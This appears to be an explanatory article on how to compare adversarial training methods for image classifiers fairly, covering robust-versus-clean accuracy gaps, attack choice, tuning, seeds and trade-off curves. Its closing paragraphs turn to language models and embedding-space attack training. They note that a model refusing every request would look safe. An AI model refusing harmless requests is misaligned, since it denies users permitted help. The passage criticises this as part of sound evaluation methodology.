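How good DyART looks on the leaderboard depends on which network it is compared with. Its WideResNet-28-10 has 93.69% clean and 63.89% robust accuracy. It looks much better than an earlier network with the same architecture and generated images, which has 87.50% and 63.38%. Compared with the network in tenth place, which has 92.44% and 67.31%, it looks less robust but slightly more accurate on clean images. The three networks used different generated images or training recipes, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the training objective.

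HAT does better on the leaderboard than its CIFAR-100 scores suggested. A small residual network trained with HAT and images from a diffusion model has 86.86% clean and 57.09% robust accuracy. The same architecture trained with a different method and the same kind of generated images has 83.53% and 56.66%. HAT's advantage in clean accuracy is too large to be sampling error, though the two training recipes may differ in more than the objective.

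### The clean accuracy that robust models give up

Papers on robustness usually compare a new robust network with older robust networks, which hides how much clean accuracy all of them have lost. In VanillaBench, Bunzel subtracts the clean accuracy of an ordinarily trained network from that of each robust one. The table gives the average difference in percentage points for three choices of ordinarily trained network.

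| Setting | Best published network | Same or similar architecture | Same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 (30 models) |

The first column overstates the accuracy lost to robust training, because the best ordinary networks often have better architectures or more training data. The other two columns are closer to that loss, but Bunzel goes too far in saying that matching the architecture isolates it, because the ordinary accuracies come from several published sources with different training recipes. For example, Bunzel's reference accuracy for WideResNet-28-10 is 96.0%, while RobustBench's own ordinarily trained network with that architecture has 94.78%. That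 1.22-point difference is a sixth of the average gap on CIFAR-10 in $\ell_\infty$.

Of the 184 matches, 94 use a related architecture because nobody has published an ordinary accuracy for the exact one. WideResNet-40-8 stands in for the much larger WideResNet-70-16, which probably makes the gap look too small. This may be why the MeanSparse network in the $\ell_2$ track appears to have 0.17 points more clean accuracy than its ordinary counterpart. In all nine exact matches in that track, the robust network is less accurate than its counterpart.

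One robust ImageNet network is 0.39 points more accurate than the ordinary network that matches it exactly, but Bunzel took the ordinary networks' ImageNet accuracies from weights trained with an older recipe, even where better weights exist. Extra data can also make the accuracy lost to robust training look smaller. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 networks in $\ell_\infty$ used additional images, and their ordinary counterparts may not have.

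Despite these problems, the results show that robust training lowers accuracy on average, since the average gap is negative for every choice of reference. To measure how much one method lowers accuracy, the researcher should train an ordinary network with the same architecture, images, augmentation and schedule, and tune both networks.

### PGD and AutoAttack on ImageNet

The choice of attack can also distort a comparison. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) list four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and confirm the scores below on the same 1,000 images, with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 4/255.

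| Network | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | Difference between attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% | 4.3 points |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% | 2.5 points |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% | 1.6 points |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% | 1.6 points |

Both attacks rank the four networks in the same order. But PGD overstates ResNet-101's accuracy by 2.7 points more than Swin-L's, so it could reverse the order of two networks with closer accuracies. Subtracting a fixed amount from every PGD score would not correct this.

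The table doesn't show that one architecture is more robust than another. ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule and weaker augmentation than the other three, and the networks range from 44.5 million to 197.8 million parameters.

### Compare whole trade-off curves

Most objectives have a coefficient that trades clean accuracy for robustness, as $\beta$ does in TRADES. If two papers report different methods, each at a single setting, the difference in their results may come entirely from the choice of coefficients.

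Suppose a new method has 84.5% clean accuracy and 49.9% robust accuracy under the PGD attack that Zhang and colleagues used to test TRADES. Its robust accuracy is 0.7 points lower than that of TRADES at $\beta=5$. TRADES has 85.22% clean and 48.22% robust accuracy at $\beta=2$, and 83.82% clean and 49.67% robust accuracy at $\beta=3$. Linear interpolation between these two settings gives about 49.0% robust accuracy at 84.5% clean accuracy, so the new method leads by about 0.9 points at matched clean accuracy.

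A trade-off curve shows a method's robust accuracy at each level of clean accuracy. One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. A method's Pareto front consists of the settings that none of its other settings dominate. If one method's front is above the other's everywhere, that method is better however the user weighs the two measures. If the fronts cross, the choice depends on how much clean accuracy the user will give up for robustness.

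### What retuning changed for certified training

Kaulen and colleagues compared certified training methods in this way. For each method and setting, they ran three searches of 100 trials. In each trial, they trained a network, fitted a statistical model to the results so far, and used it to pick the next configuration predicted to improve the front. The searches covered the learning rate, the training schedule, the training radius, the attack, and the coefficients of each loss. They scored every trial using bounds that take little compute, then checked a selection of the best configurations with a complete verifier.

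The table gives clean and certified accuracy in percent, first from the CTBench benchmark and then for a configuration from the new searches.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, earlier | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| IBP, retuned | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP, earlier | 67.60 / 57.11 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 28.44 / 22.14 |
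| CROWN-IBP, retuned | 76.33 / 60.94 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR, earlier | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| SABR, retuned | 80.15 / 64.44 | 56.06 / 34.26 | 42.10 / 27.42 |
| MTL-IBP, earlier | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

At the two small radii, SABR and MTL-IBP still beat the older IBP and CROWN-IBP. But on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP's lead over CROWN-IBP in certified accuracy shrinks from 7.3 points to 3.6. MTL-IBP still certifies slightly more images than SABR, but it no longer beats SABR on both measures, because SABR does better at high clean accuracy.

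No method is clearly best at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that IBP and CROWN-IBP are best at high clean accuracy, while SABR and MTL-IBP are best at high certified accuracy. In the table, however, SABR has the highest clean accuracy and IBP the highest certified accuracy among the retuned networks. The table includes only a few configurations from each front, and the differences in certified accuracy are about one percentage point, so neither reading is strong evidence for a ranking.

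Retuning also weakens the case for some 2026 methods. On TinyImageNet, retuned MTL-IBP has 2.5 points higher certified accuracy than AD-CERT and almost the same clean accuracy. AD-CERT might also improve if it were tuned with the same number of trials.

Kaulen and colleagues retrained published configurations in their own library and got similar results, so different code does not explain the gains. But the searches inflated the gains by choosing configurations on the test images, a common practice in this field that Kaulen and colleagues call "clearly problematic". When they tuned on held-out training images instead, performance on the test images was worse along nearly the whole front. Some of that loss may be due to having a fifth fewer images to train on.

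Picking the best of many single runs also favours lucky results. If ten configurations are equally good and their results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.25 points, the best result from one run of each will be about 0.4 points too high on average. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained their chosen configurations with three seeds, some configurations on the front were worse than others on both measures.

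The method takes a lot of computation, but verification can be much shorter. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 left the fronts unchanged and, for MTL-IBP at 2/255, reduced total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208. Cutting the number of training trials did more harm.

### What an average over radii rewards

Averaging accuracy over all radii gives the average margin, so it also rewards margins that aren't needed to meet the requirement. Limiting the range of radii reduces this problem. Suppose two classifiers have the following margins on five images, in units of 1/255.

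| Classifier | Margins | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 9, 9, 9, 10 | 80% | 7.4 |
| B | 0, 3, 7, 16, 24 | 40% | 10.0 |

B has the larger average margin, but A withstands the required attack on twice as many images. If the average covers only radii up to 8/255, A scores 80% and B scores 65%. An average should therefore include only the radii at which an attack is plausible.

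The range of attack radii also matters in real comparisons. In Xu and colleagues' table, TRADES averages slightly higher accuracy than DyART over the four attack radii from 4/255 to 16/255 (45.80% against 45.74%). If the average includes clean accuracy, DyART is ahead, at 53.70% against 53.22%.

Scionis and colleagues imagine a network whose margin on each image is the largest that any network in the pool achieves. They divide the area under each real network's accuracy curve by the area under the imaginary network's curve, and call the ratio the Defense Optimality Index. The divisor is the same for every network, so the index ranks them by average margin.

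This kind of average does not always favour a method designed to enlarge margins. One of their 20 CIFAR-10 networks, from Xu and colleagues and apparently trained with DyART, ranks fourth under AutoAttack at 8/255, with 64.8% accuracy. By the index it ranks fifth, behind a network with only 62.5% accuracy at 8/255. This may be because DyART's cost function ignores margins above a threshold.

### A fair test of a new objective

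The following procedure puts these controls together.

1. Fix the perturbation set, network, training images and augmentation. Decide before training which result will settle the comparison, such as AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 with 84% clean accuracy.
2. Choose strong baselines. For a new margin or neighbourhood objective, these should include PGD training and TRADES, both with averaged weights, and an ordinarily trained network to measure the loss of clean accuracy.
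3. Set a limit on computation and count the attack steps. If the new method needs many more gradient computations per image, as BETA-AT does, PGD training should have the chance to use a longer attack or schedule at the same total.
4. Give each method the same number of tuning trials. Score them on held-out images, and vary the coefficient that controls the trade-off.
5. Retrain the best settings with at least five new random seeds and choose every checkpoint by the same rule.
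6. Run the same strong attacks on all the networks, with an additional attack designed for each objective. Measure accuracy over the whole range of relevant radii.
7. Compare the methods at matched clean accuracy, then show both trade-off curves.
8. Remove the new term from the objective and repeat the training with everything else unchanged. If extra data was part of the original claim, test both objectives with and without it, because the data may help one objective more.

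The number of seeds determines how small a difference the test can detect. If each method's results have a standard deviation of 0.25 points across seeds, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about 0.57 points with three seeds per method and 0.23 with ten. Supporting a claimed gain of half a point therefore takes more than three seeds per method.

Some candidates can be rejected without running the full attacks. Scionis and colleagues suggest first running a combination of attacks with 4,000 queries per image. More queries can only lower the candidate's accuracy curve, so if it is already below the baseline's curve after 12,000 queries, the candidate has lost under that test and the remaining queries are unnecessary.

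### How far results on image classifiers reach

A gain in one norm often doesn't carry over to another. Scionis and colleagues tested two networks with the same architecture, both trained with HAT, one in $\ell_\infty$ and the other in $\ell_2$. By average margin, the $\ell_\infty$-trained network ranked ninth of 20 in $\ell_\infty$ and thirteenth in $\ell_2$. The $\ell_2$-trained network ranked twelfth in $\ell_\infty$ and first in $\ell_2$.

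Adversarial training can make a classifier worse at handling natural changes. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest level of simulated fog. The ordinarily trained network classified 74.4% correctly, while the three adversarially trained ones classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training does help on average across all the corruptions in the collection that includes this fog.

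Robust classifiers also don't necessarily divide images into classes as people do. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed so that two of four robust classifiers would confidently choose different classes. They then asked 60 people to choose between the same two classes. Each classifier agreed with people about half the time on the pictures it was used to make. The design guarantees an average of 50%, because a person who agrees with one classifier must disagree with the other. A better test used 17 robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

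Language models differ even more from the models in these experiments. A language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding, so training can run PGD on the embeddings within a small norm ball, as it does on pixels. But an attacker who writes a prompt can replace, add or reorder whole words, which may move the embeddings far outside the ball. Also, most points inside the ball don't correspond to any text.

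Robustness to bounded changes in the embeddings therefore neither guarantees robustness to real prompts nor is necessary for it. To find out whether such training helps, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the embedding attack, using equal data and computation, and then attack each version with text prompts designed for it. They would also have to check how well both versions answer harmless requests, because a model that refuses every request would never give a harmful answer.
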